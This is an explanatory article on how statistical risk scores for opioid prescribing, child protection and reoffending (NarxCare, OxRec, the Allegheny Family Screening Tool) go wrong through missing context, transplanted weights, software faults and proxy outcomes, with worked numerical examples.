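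The database records what a pharmacy dispensed but not what it was for. Bamboo Health lists several factors that the score leaves out but that may influence the risk of a fatal overdose, including depression, substance use conditions, lung, liver and kidney disease, and earlier overdoses. Most of these probably raise the risk, so the score will tend to be too low for people who have them. It will tend to be too high for people whose illness requires several specialists, because it doesn't account for this innocent explanation for a suspicious pattern.

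The pattern is a warning sign. NarxCare's *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators (Guidance on Page 2)* describes its indicators as predictors of accidental overdose death and cites published research for them. In American insurance data, 5% of patients who shopped around extensively for doctors and pharmacies showed evidence of opioid abuse, compared with 0.28% of those with no sign of shopping around. Even so, 95% of the extensive shoppers showed no such evidence.

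Some flagged patients are very ill. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) cites a finding that 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged for "doctor shopping" have cancer. In that finding, doctor shopping means using five prescribers and five pharmacies within 90 days. Cancer does not rule out misuse, so some of these flags may be correct. By 2017, only about 5 in every 100,000 insured patients with prescriptions for controlled drugs met this definition in a given quarter. NarxCare's scores affect more people, because they rise gradually with each extra prescriber. One patient told KFF Health News, in *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, that being sick and having several surgeries and different doctors "goes against me".

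The company told WIRED that its algorithm focuses on rapid changes in drug use and gives less weight to people who have held several prescriptions at stable levels for a long time. This should help someone with long-standing back pain, but it would do less for a patient whose cancer was diagnosed last month, because her prescriptions have changed rapidly.

The best-known case of a misplaced record involves Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. In July 2020 she went to hospital in severe pain, and doctors gave her opioids through a drip. On the fourth day a staff member told her she would get no more, mentioned the high scores in her chart, and said she needed help that was "not pain-related". The hospital discharged her, and about two weeks later her gynaecologist stopped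 treating her because of a NarxCare report.

Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation in her two dogs' prescriptions. Their vets had prescribed opioids, barbiturates and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), which dogs can need in very large doses. Prescriptions for animals are recorded under the owner's name, so the software apparently counted the dogs' drugs as Kathryn's own, as if she were collecting dangerous drugs from many doctors. She also took opioids and a benzodiazepine herself, a combination that does raise the risk of overdose, so the dogs may account for only part of her score. The company says it is "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to raise an owner's scores.

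Patients who find incorrect data can ask the state to correct it. But the system records a dog's prescription under its owner's name, so that entry is not a clerical error. Kathryn was still trying to clear her record when WIRED published her story.

The evidence that the scores work is thin. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes a peer-reviewed study's favourable conclusion that the Narx Score could be "a useful initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". That study, by Cochran and colleagues, compared the scores of patients in Ohio and Indiana with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The two measures agreed only modestly, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Patients who were in more severe pain, disabled, retired or on leave from work were among the most likely to have a high score without reporting risky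 drug use, as one would expect if illness produces the same indicators as misuse. Some of these patients may also have underreported their drug use, which would make the scores look worse than they are.

In *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, and about as good as simpler methods that look for red flags. No study had tested what happens to patients when doctors use it. McElfresh and colleagues contrast the score with STORM, which the US veterans' health service built to predict overdoses and suicides. STORM's developers tested it on 1.1 million patients, nearly every veteran who received an opioid prescription from the service in 2010. Later randomised studies measured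 the effects of using it.

The intended meaning of a NarxCare score is also unclear. Bamboo Health says the Overdose Risk Score does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose, and that nobody should deny a patient medication because of the score alone. Yet the company calculates the score by comparing a patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of an overdose, and McElfresh and colleagues found user guides that recommended specific actions for different score ranges. A doctor who sees a high score in a patient's chart is likely to treat it as a prediction.

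Putting a score inside a fuller medical record does not guarantee better results. Epic, the records company that sells the sepsis model, also has an opioid risk score. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, the score flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

### What case notes add

In child protection, caseworkers write down a great deal of context, but most tools don't use it. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested whether the caseworkers' notes would improve predictions. They used records from an agency in the American Midwest whose caseworkers help parents get their children back. The models predicted whether a family's case would end with the child returning to the parents, which happened in more than 80% of cases.

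The agency used two assessment forms. Parents rate their own attitudes to raising children on the AAPI, and caseworkers rate things such as the home, the parents' abilities and the child's wellbeing on the NCFAS. Staff try to get both completed at the start and end, but many forms were missing. The notes covered 277 families and averaged about 3,300 words each after cleaning. Moon and colleagues condensed them with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It described each family's notes as a mixture of 19 topics, so a prediction model received only 19 proportions.

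The researchers trained 14 models, a random forest and a support vector machine for each combination of forms and notes. A support vector machine looks for a boundary between two classes of cases. They trained each model on 70% of the families and tested it on the rest. The table shows the random forests' results, with the published rates converted into counts. A flag means the model predicted that the child would not go home.

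| Information used | Families tested | Accuracy | Non-returns flagged | Returns wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' form | 44 | 86% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 |
| Caseworkers' form | 67 | 81% | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 |
| Both forms | 40 | 83% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 |
| Notes only | 84 | 70% | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 |
| Parents' form and notes | 44 | 84% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 |
| Caseworkers' form and notes | 67 | 81% | 0 of 11 | 2 of 56 |
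| Both forms and notes | 40 | 80% | 0 of 7 | 1 of 33 |

The models that used the forms were accurate only because they predicted that nearly every child would go home. Predicting a return home for all 44 families in the first row would have given the same 86% accuracy. The model that used only the notes was a little better at finding children who did not return, but only 5 of its 21 flags (about 24%) were right. Flagging families at random would have been right about 17% of the time, because 17% of the families in that model's test had a child who did not return. Combining the notes and forms did not help.

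Moon and colleagues point out that a coin toss would have found half of the non-returns, more than the 36% that the notes model found. That comparison is unfair to the notes model, which wrongly flagged 23% of the families whose children went home, because a coin would have flagged half of them. A bigger problem is that the tests were small. The difference between one case in six and five in 14 could easily be chance, and the models were tested on different sets of families. Moon and colleagues conclude that the forms are "largely irrelevant" to the outcome, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few cases. They also suggest that the forms might fail for a reason unrelated to missing context. Parents usually want their children back, and these caseworkers' job is to make that happen, so both have a motive to give favourable ratings.

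The forms rate a parent's attitudes and a family's condition, while the notes record what people did and how others responded. One note describes a parent who had not been able to keep a job for more than a month. Another describes a parent who sat down with her baby while the caseworker explained how much babies love attention. In a third, a parent said she had tried to reach the foster parents about her children but could not get through. On a form, a lack of contact might look like a lack of interest. Other notes record help from the agency, such as following up on the delivery of a stove and a fridge.

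Topic modelling discards most of this. It can show that a family's notes contain a lot about visits, but not who was at fault when a visit fell through. A language model that read the notes in full would lose less, but the notes themselves have gaps. Some caseworkers described how a child felt on the drive to see a parent, while others described only the travel arrangements. During criminal investigations, caseworkers deliberately left details out. Moon and colleagues therefore advise against using notes to predict how a case will end, and would rather use large collections of them to study how agencies work.

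### When asking beats more data

A human can ask each person about whatever seems odd in their case, while a machine can use many more facts but uses the same ones for everybody. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) compare the two mathematically in *The Value of Context*. In their examples, dizziness means something different if the patient is fasting, and an arrest means something different if the job applicant is an environmental activist.

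In their model, n yes-or-no facts describe a person, and together they determine the quantity that the evaluator wants to know, such as the severity of an illness:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Both evaluators know the standard facts, such as symptoms and test results. The machine also sees a large share of the remaining facts. The human sees a smaller share, but it can be a different set for each person. Both then estimate y by averaging over every combination of the facts they have not seen, as the pharmacy's tool does. The value of context is the most that a person could gain from the human's freedom to choose:

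value of context = max over H of u(estimate given H) − u(estimate given the standard facts alone)

Here H is any set of extra facts small enough for the human to take in, and u measures how well off the person is as a result of the estimate.

Context can greatly improve a prediction. Suppose that y equals c when x₁ and x₂ are the same and −c when they differ. An evaluator who knows only x₁ has to estimate zero, but learning x₂ moves the estimate to c or −c. A less extreme version happens in the pharmacy, where having many doctors means something different for a patient with cancer than for one without it.

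But Iakovlev and Liang prove that, on average, the value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. The proof assumes that the person has no idea which of the extra facts matter or in which direction, and that y stays equally hard to predict however long the list becomes.

A longer list helps the human by offering more facts to choose from, but it also makes each fact less decisive. The estimate still averages over all the combinations of the other facts, and averages over very many combinations come out close together. The second effect is stronger. With 14 facts, none of them standard, there are 16,384 possible combinations. A human who can learn 10% of the facts learns one and still has to average over 8,192 combinations, while a machine that receives 90% of them gets 12 and averages over four. Under mild conditions, 14 facts are already enough for someone who wants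 an accurate assessment to do better with the machine, even if the human always asks the most helpful question.

The conclusion reverses for people who would lose more from a bad assessment than they would gain from a good one. They do better with the human, but only because the human learns less about them, and having less information keeps the estimates from spreading as far in either direction.

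The theorem offers little support for a tool like NarxCare. The model counts facts whose meaning is already well understood as standard, and assumes the machine has all of them. NarxCare doesn't have the diagnosis, although any doctor knows that cancer can explain a run of opioid prescriptions. Iakovlev and Liang also show that context typically remains valuable when only a few facts matter and the human can learn them all. A broken leg is the extreme case, since that one fact settles the question and everyone knows what it implies.

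Their model favors people by assuming that a human draws the right conclusion from whatever she learns, which Meehl doubted. It also favors machines by assuming that they see more facts than people do. But the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts and the Overdose Risk Score uses ten inputs, and a doctor can learn more than that from a patient's chart and a short conversation.

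## Tools used on people they were not built for

A pretrial officer can answer every question about a defendant correctly and still get a wrong estimate if the formula's weights come from a different group of defendants. Suppose a second court copies the formula from Dana's court. The second court's defendants mostly live near the courthouse, and for any set of answers, their odds of missing a hearing are half those in Dana's court. A defendant there with Dana's answers has a 20% risk, but the formula gives 33%, so the court flags her even though her risk is below the 25% threshold. Dana's court could have the same problem after a few years if, for instance, it began sending text reminders.

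This error is easy to repair because it is the same for everyone. Subtracting 0.7 from the formula's constant of −2.5 halves all the odds. This kind of adjustment, called recalibration, leaves the AUC unchanged.

Changing an indicator's definition does more damage. Suppose clerks in the second court record a missed date whenever a defendant arrives an hour late. A recorded miss now covers many people who did turn up, so it is a weaker sign of future absence, and the weight of 1.2 is too high. Lowering the constant would correct the average, but the estimates would still be too high for defendants with a recorded miss and too low for everyone else. The court must either go back to the old definition or re-estimate all the weights from its own cases, as hospitals can now do with Epic's sepsis model.

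### A Swedish formula in the Netherlands

In 2016 researchers at Oxford University published OxRec, a formula for predicting whether people will reoffend after leaving prison. The Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 and used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Probation officers include its estimates in reports advising prosecutors and judges on conditions, such as treatment or a ban from certain places, that might keep a suspect or offender from reoffending. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), concluded that the service had never applied OxRec correctly.

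OxRec calculates a score from the answers to thirteen questions about factors such as age, previous violence, education, income and drug misuse. In the formula for violent offences, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the score and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The developers used Cox regression, which models when people reoffend as well as whether they do, so the weights act on the rate of reoffending. Being a woman multiplies that rate by about 0.26, and drug misuse by about 1.5. The software then converts the score into the probability of a new offence within one year and within two years. For offences of any kind, a two-year probability below 30% counts as low risk and one of 50% or more as high. For violent offences, the limits are 10% and 30%.

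OxRec's weights come from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service applied them to prisoners, to convicted people outside prison and to suspects whom no court had convicted. Before adopting the tool, it asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. This group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, and the predicted risks were far too high.

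An AUC of 0.68 is ordinary for a tool of this kind. Some of the fall may not be due to the weights, because any formula ranks people less well when they are more alike. The overestimated risks were a more urgent problem, and the developers corrected them by multiplying every estimate by the same factor. This brought the average into line with Dutch reoffending in 2011 and 2012. The developers kept the Swedish weights, and the inspectorate found that the service had no plans to repeat the test.

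Eleven of the thirteen questions also had different definitions in the two countries. In the Swedish data, people counted as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for one's own children, so a full-time parent gets the weight the developers estimated for paid workers. If such parents reoffend more often than paid workers, the tool underestimates their risk, and multiplying everyone's estimate by the same factor doesn't fix that. The researchers who ran the Dutch test thought the new definitions might have contributed to its weaker results.

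### The two missing variables

The Swedish formula also used migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch service left out migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the constitution. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

If that weight were 0.40 (an invented figure), everyone would have 0.123 added to their score. People with a migration background would score 0.277 lower than under the original formula, and everyone else 0.123 higher. Across the Swedish prisoners, these differences would cancel out. Adding the same amount to everyone's score cannot change the order of the scores, and recalibration corrects its effect on the average.

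The Dutch records did not show who had a severe mental illness, so the formula treats everyone as if they had none. Officers cannot record such an illness, although a question about psychological problems in general remains. The original formula gives people with a severe mental illness a higher score, so the Dutch version underestimates their risk. The inspectorate points out that analysts normally fill in a variable this way when they calculate risks for a whole population, as in a validation study, but it produces errors for individuals.

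Dropping a variable also makes the other weights wrong, because the software estimated them all together. For example, the weight on drug misuse reflects how much more often people who misuse drugs reoffend than people who don't but have the same other answers, including on severe mental illness. If the formula no longer includes mental illness, drug misuse becomes partly a sign of it, and the weight on drug misuse should change.

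Suppose everyone in a population has a baseline risk of 20%. Drug misuse adds 10 percentage points and psychosis adds 20. Half the population misuses drugs, and psychosis affects 30% of them and 5% of everyone else.

| | Actual risk | Psychosis scored as absent | After recalibration | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug misuse and psychosis | 50% | 30% | 34.2% | 36% |
| Drug misuse only | 30% | 30% | 34.2% | 36% |
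| Psychosis only | 40% | 20% | 22.8% | 21% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 22.8% | 21% |

Scoring everyone as free of psychosis gives an average estimate of 25%, but 28.5% will reoffend. Recalibration corrects the average by multiplying every estimate by 1.14. However, 36% of drug misusers reoffend, so their estimate is still too low, and the estimate for everyone else is too high. Refitting corrects the average for both groups by raising the effect of drug misuse from 10 percentage points to 15. Drug misusers with and without psychosis still get the same estimate unless an officer records the illness.

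Refitting takes many local cases with known outcomes, because weights from a small sample are unreliable. Recalibration may need only one new number, so a small agency might reasonably choose it instead. That reasoning hardly applies to the Dutch service, which had 15,401 cases before it started using OxRec and has collected far more since. The inspectorate says the service could have refitted the tool either before it started or later.

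Refitting the formula without migration background could, however, make another problem worse. The inspectorate found that two of the remaining inputs, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, are probable stand-ins for race or nationality, and that the service had not met the strict legal conditions for using them. The new weights on these inputs could absorb part of the effect of migration background, just as drug misuse absorbs part of the effect of psychosis in the example.

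Removing these variables might also reduce accuracy. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, agreed in a written exchange with a member of parliament that ignoring predictive factors can make estimates less realistic (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). She said the service would remove variables only if they discriminated without justification. Removing the neighbourhood score would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since the service says the score shifts estimates by only 0 to 2% on average.

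### Software faults and the 21%

The service's software contained three more errors, all present since 2018. OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the software swapped them, so estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for people who had not been in prison. The software also treated anyone who had served less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, so the two errors cancelled out for them. Finally, the weight for drug misuse in the formula for offences of any kind was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the predicted rate of reoffending about 6% too low for people who misused drugs.

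The inspectorate measured the combined effect of these faults and the two missing variables by testing every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It ran each one through the service's version of OxRec and through the intended formula, which included both variables and the Dutch recalibration.

| Result of the service's version | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
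| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the probability was too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when the probability was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

In the simulation, the risk category for any new offence was wrong in about 21% of combinations. It was too low twice as often as too high, so the faults caused more missed warnings than false positives. The errors were smaller for violence because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less.

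These are percentages of combinations, not of people. The methods annex describes no weighting by how common each combination is, so one that fits thousands of clients counts the same as one that fits nobody. For example, half of the simulated people are women. Suppose the category were wrong for 30% of the women's combinations and 12% of the men's, which averages 21%. In a caseload that was 90% male, about 14% of people would be in the wrong category. If the two figures were swapped, about 28% would be. The true share of wrong categories in the Netherlands could be well above or below 21%.

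The balance between underestimates and overestimates is uncertain for the same reason. The swapped formulas raised the estimates for people who had not been in prison. If these people make up a larger share of the real caseload than of the simulation, overestimates were more common than the table suggests.

A category counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the one the intended formula would give, whether or not the person went on to reoffend. The 21% excludes any harm done by the Swedish weights and the changed definitions, which affect both versions equally. But it includes the effect of omitting migration background, which the service did deliberately, for a good legal reason.

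Official statements have treated the figure as a share of real cases. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), says the risk assessment was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", but the figure comes from a simulation of possible answers, which cannot show how many real recommendations were affected. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), attributes the whole 21% to software faults, although the simulation also covered the two missing variables.

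Members of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early and how many decisions had been wrong. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, replied that nobody can establish this, because the advice always rested on an officer's judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. She is probably right about the advice, but the service could run its stored answers through the corrected software and count how many clients the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight had put in the wrong category. She also told Coenradie that she knew of no case in which the tool had led to an unjustly harsh sentence, but that is weak evidence if nobody can trace the tool's effects.

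### What officers learned about OxRec

Officers who knew how OxRec worked could have corrected some of its errors. For instance, an officer whose client has psychosis could raise the estimate if she knew it was calculated as if he had none. The inspectorate found that the service did not explain OxRec well enough for officers to judge when it was less reliable. The software also did not show them how much each answer contributed to the estimate.

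The training encouraged officers to trust OxRec. They heard in a podcast from the training that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. According to the podcast, an officer who thought a client was medium risk when OxRec rated the risk as low could check how close the percentage was to the boundary and adjust her own judgement accordingly. The comparison with a coin is unfair to these officers, who first work through nine areas of the client's life, from housing to addiction.

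The training material also said that OxRec supplements the officer's judgement and that officers may depart from it if they give reasons. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the government's Algorithm Register, adds that trainers explain that a score compares a person with a group average. It also reports that research commissioned by the service found that officers use the tool as intended. In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. That figure doesn't show how much OxRec influenced them, because they might often have reached the same conclusion without it.

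### The tools for sexual offences

Dutch officers use three other imported tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R adds up points for fixed facts such as age and earlier convictions. STABLE-2007 covers traits that can change, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers short-term warning signs, such as emotional collapse or access to potential victims. The inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculates the scores. Officers who use these tools get about six months of training.

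The evidence behind these tools is old and mostly foreign. STATIC-99R's developers used largely North American data from 1957 to 2007. A Dutch study of the tool found a respectable AUC of 0.74, but it covered men who were in prison or care institutions from 1995 to 2002. The probation service also assesses suspects and people who have never been in custody. The study did not examine calibration, so it is unknown whether the developers' reoffending percentages hold for Dutch offenders. The inspectorate found no Dutch validation of STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007.

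Officers can also misread the categories because they see no percentages for these tools. STATIC-99R's "high" category starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, by the developers' figures. A 20% chance would be medium on OxRec's scale for violence and low on its scale for offences of any kind. According to the manuals, officers who use more than one of the three tools should combine the results, but the software doesn't do this for them.

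### The pause

The inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. Van Bruggen defended the delay by saying that the service first had to prepare new working arrangements because so many officers used OxRec. Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using structured professional judgement and checks by colleagues. The three tools for sexual offences remain in use because the ministry saw nothing in the report that required pausing them.

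The ministry wants OxRec back in use once the service has made all the improvements, because it believes the tool makes advice more consistent and efficient. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether OxRec has returned to use. According to its Algorithm Register entry, last changed on 16 February 2026, OxRec is "In development" and the service is repeating the Dutch validation.

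A new validation can show whether the estimates are right on average for today's clients and how well they rank those clients by risk, but it won't correct weights fitted to Swedish data or detect an illness that nobody records. The inspectorate classes OxRec as an AI system under EU law, a reading that *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) finds defensible but unsettled. The inspectorate also recommends that the service refit OxRec periodically. Even after refitting, clients with psychosis will still get estimates that are too low unless the service also records severe mental illness.

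## Predicting a recorded stand-in for the harm

Refitting OxRec to Dutch clients would match its estimates to Dutch reoffending records, but those records contain only offences that came to official attention. Most risk tools share this limitation, though Dana's court is an exception because it sees every missed hearing. Developers need thousands of past cases with known outcomes and can seldom observe the harm itself, so they train the model on a recorded event that tends to accompany it. This proxy outcome might be an arrest instead of a crime, a child's removal from home instead of abuse, or the fraud that inspectors found instead of all fraud.

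A validation study that checks flags against arrest records can therefore misjudge them. If police arrest an innocent man whom a tool has flagged, the study counts the flag as correct. If they never catch a guilty man whom it has flagged, the study counts a false positive.

### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose a benefits agency pays two groups of 10,000 people, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. Inspectors check 40% of the claims in group A and 10% in group B. They choose claims at random within each group and find every error in the claims they check.

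| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Claims checked | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors recorded | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |

A model that treats unchecked claims as free of error would rate group A as four times as risky as group B. With a threshold of 1%, it would flag everyone in A and nobody in B. The model would appear perfectly calibrated in a validation study that used the same agency's records. If the agency then moved all 5,000 checks to group A, it would record errors in 2.5% of A's claims and none of B's. The next version of the model, trained on those records, would predict no errors in group B.

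This agency could solve the problem by training the model only on checked claims, because 200 out of 4,000 and 50 out of 1,000 are both 5%. That works because the inspectors chose which claims to check at random, but most agencies pick the cases that look worst.

### Outcomes known for only some people

The selective-labels problem arises when an agency learns the outcome only for people it treated in a particular way. A child protection agency must investigate a home to find out what is happening there, and a court must release a defendant to find out whether she will return.

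Suppose a hotline's tool flags 1,000 reports. Staff investigate 400 of them and find harm in 200. The agency has no record of whether the other 600 involved harm, so the number of false positives could be anything from 200 to 800, and the positive predictive value anything from 80% to 20%. If harm were as common in the other 600 as in the 400, there would be 500 false positives. But staff probably investigated the reports that sounded worst, so harm may be less common in the rest. If it were present in only 20% of them, there would be 680 false positives.

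An agency's actions can also change the outcome. A family that gets useful help after an investigation may never come to the agency's attention again, so it looks low-risk in the files. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. They write Y for the recorded outcome, Y(0) for what would happen without the agency's intervention, and X for the indicators. Hotline staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, E[Y(0) | X]. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever staff happened to do. Developers can get the first quantity from families whom nobody investigated:

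E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, not investigated]

This holds only if, among families with the same indicators, the decision to investigate was unrelated to their underlying risk. Some families with each set of indicators must also have gone uninvestigated. A screener who investigates because the caller sounded terrified breaks the first condition, since the tool has no record of the caller's voice. Missing context can therefore distort the data developers use to build a tool as well as its later estimates.

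### How Allegheny County built its tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. It helps hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when the allegation is abuse or severe neglect, so most of the reports left to staff to decide on concern neglect.

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers built the tool's second version. They linked the hotline's reports to county records on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, births, and treatment for mental illness and addiction, which gave them 451 variables for each child. LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables that add little, kept 126 of them. The model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from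 home within two years. Software converts this into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5% of the children in the developers' data. About 55% of the children who scored 20, the highest-risk group, were removed.

Staff see one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label, and the software selects an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Under slightly different rules in 2019, 24% of reports got the label. A child was later removed from the home in 43% or 47.6% of these cases; the developers give both figures. More than half of the flags were therefore wrong even about removal, the model's proxy for harm, although its AUC was 0.76.

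The developers had 82,211 records, one for each child in each report, but they trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 that staff had investigated. Nobody knows whether investigating the other 44% would have led to removals, yet the tool scores every new report. Suppose 100 families have identical records, and staff investigate the 50 whose callers sound most worrying. If 20 of those families have a child removed, and only 5 of the other 50 would have after an investigation, the true rate is 25%, but the model estimates 40%. If screeners had any skill at spotting danger in a call, the scores will be too high for the kind of report they used to dismiss, and testing the model on investigated cases cannot reveal the error.

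The first version of the AFST also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped that target partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes, which can produce many calls about the same issue. Removal is closer to serious harm, but it is an official decision, so a child may suffer for years without being removed or be removed by a court when she would have been safe at home.

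The county has not always distinguished foster care placement from harm. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) said that the tool predicted placement, but the department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years".

The Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* reports a case where the difference matters. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their baby daughter to hospital because she had stopped drinking her bottles and become weak. Child welfare officials told them they were negligent and placed her in foster care. The family's lawyer says she was diagnosed more than a year later with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste. The county will not say what score the family had. If it was high, it counts as a correct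 prediction because the girl was removed, even if her condition was the reason she wouldn't eat.

### The audit of the AFST and the county's answers

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, led an audit of the tool's design using data and model weights from the county. The auditors twice asked the county for comment before publishing the audit as *The Devil is in the Details* in 2023, but the county did not comment. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool does not cite the audit either, so the county's answers have to come from documents and statements on the same subjects.

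The auditors object that the AFST predicts the agency's own future action, which the score can influence. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) had already argued that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. It also says that investigators never see the score. Both facts weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it, because the score still influences which families the county investigates, and an uninvestigated family is unlikely to end up before a judge.

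Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that the model might be predicting how the system responds rather than the underlying danger. To check, they compared its flags with records from the local children's hospital. The table gives the odds of a later hospital visit for children flagged as high-risk, divided by the odds for other children.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
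|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This is the county's best evidence that the score reflects more than official habits, but its link with abuse is modest. If 1% of unflagged children had an abusive injury, about 1.5% of flagged children would. The developers included cancer as a check because abuse does not cause it, so its ratio should be close to 1. For all children, the cancer ratio was 1.23, which could be due to chance. But among non-Black children, it was statistically significant and slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury. Some of the association in that group may therefore come from something other than abuse, such as poor general health.

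The audit also criticises the use of the highest score in the household. In its example, a five-year-old named in a report scores 5, and the child's siblings score 10 and 18. The whole family is labelled high-risk because of the teenager who scores 18, whom nobody has reported as a victim. Only 15% of children score between 18 and 20, but a household with several children is more likely to include one of them. In the auditors' analysis, 33% of Black households would have received the label, compared with 20% of other households, and household size did not explain the gap. The county already assessed every child named in a report before it adopted the tool, but that practice does not determine which score staff should see.

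The auditors also objected to some of the data. In 27% of reports about Black households, somebody had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% for other households. A record of treatment for mental illness or addiction could add up to three points to a child's score. The data included these records only for people who had used public services, so a parent with a private therapist would look safer. Some indicators record whether a person has ever been in jail or on probation, and no later conduct can change them. When the auditors retrained the model without the probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing these "ever in" indicators had the same effect.

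Before the audit came out, the county said in a Fortune story (2023) that it used disability data because they help predict removal. That does not answer the objection if officials are quicker to remove children from disabled parents. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in child welfare and disability, told the Associated Press that there was no evidence that disabled parents harm their children more often, although they are overrepresented in the child welfare system. The county also told the Associated Press that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse. This is a better argument because it is about the harm itself, but it supports using only a child's disability as an indicator, not a parent's.

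The county points out that the model does not use race, but accepts that other indicators, such as criminal history, are correlated with it. Its 2024 review also cites evidence that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the county began using the AFST. Among reports naming five or more people, removing the "ever in" indicators would have reduced the racial gap in flags from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

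The auditors also tested the models against removals, so the small changes in AUC show that the disputed records barely help to predict removals, but not whether they help to predict harm.

### When an extra indicator makes predictions worse

When a model is trained to predict a proxy, adding an indicator can improve its predictions of the proxy while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often include every indicator they have because they expect training to filter out the useless ones.

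Suppose 1,000 people live in a heavily policed area and 1,000 in a lightly policed one. In each area, 500 people commit one offence every year and the others commit none. Each year, police arrest half of the offenders in the heavily policed area and a tenth of those in the lightly policed one. A court wants to assess people who had no arrests in the first year.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
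|---|---|---|
| No arrest in the first year | 750 | 950 |
| Of these, will offend in the second year | 250 (33%) | 450 (47%) |
| Of these, will be arrested in the second year | 125 (17%) | 45 (5%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch more offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed area are less likely to offend than those in the other area. But they are more than three times as likely to be arrested, so a model trained on arrests will rank the two groups in the wrong order if its inputs include the area. If they don't, the model will give everyone with a clean record the same 10% risk score, which is far below their true risk of offending but doesn't reverse the order.

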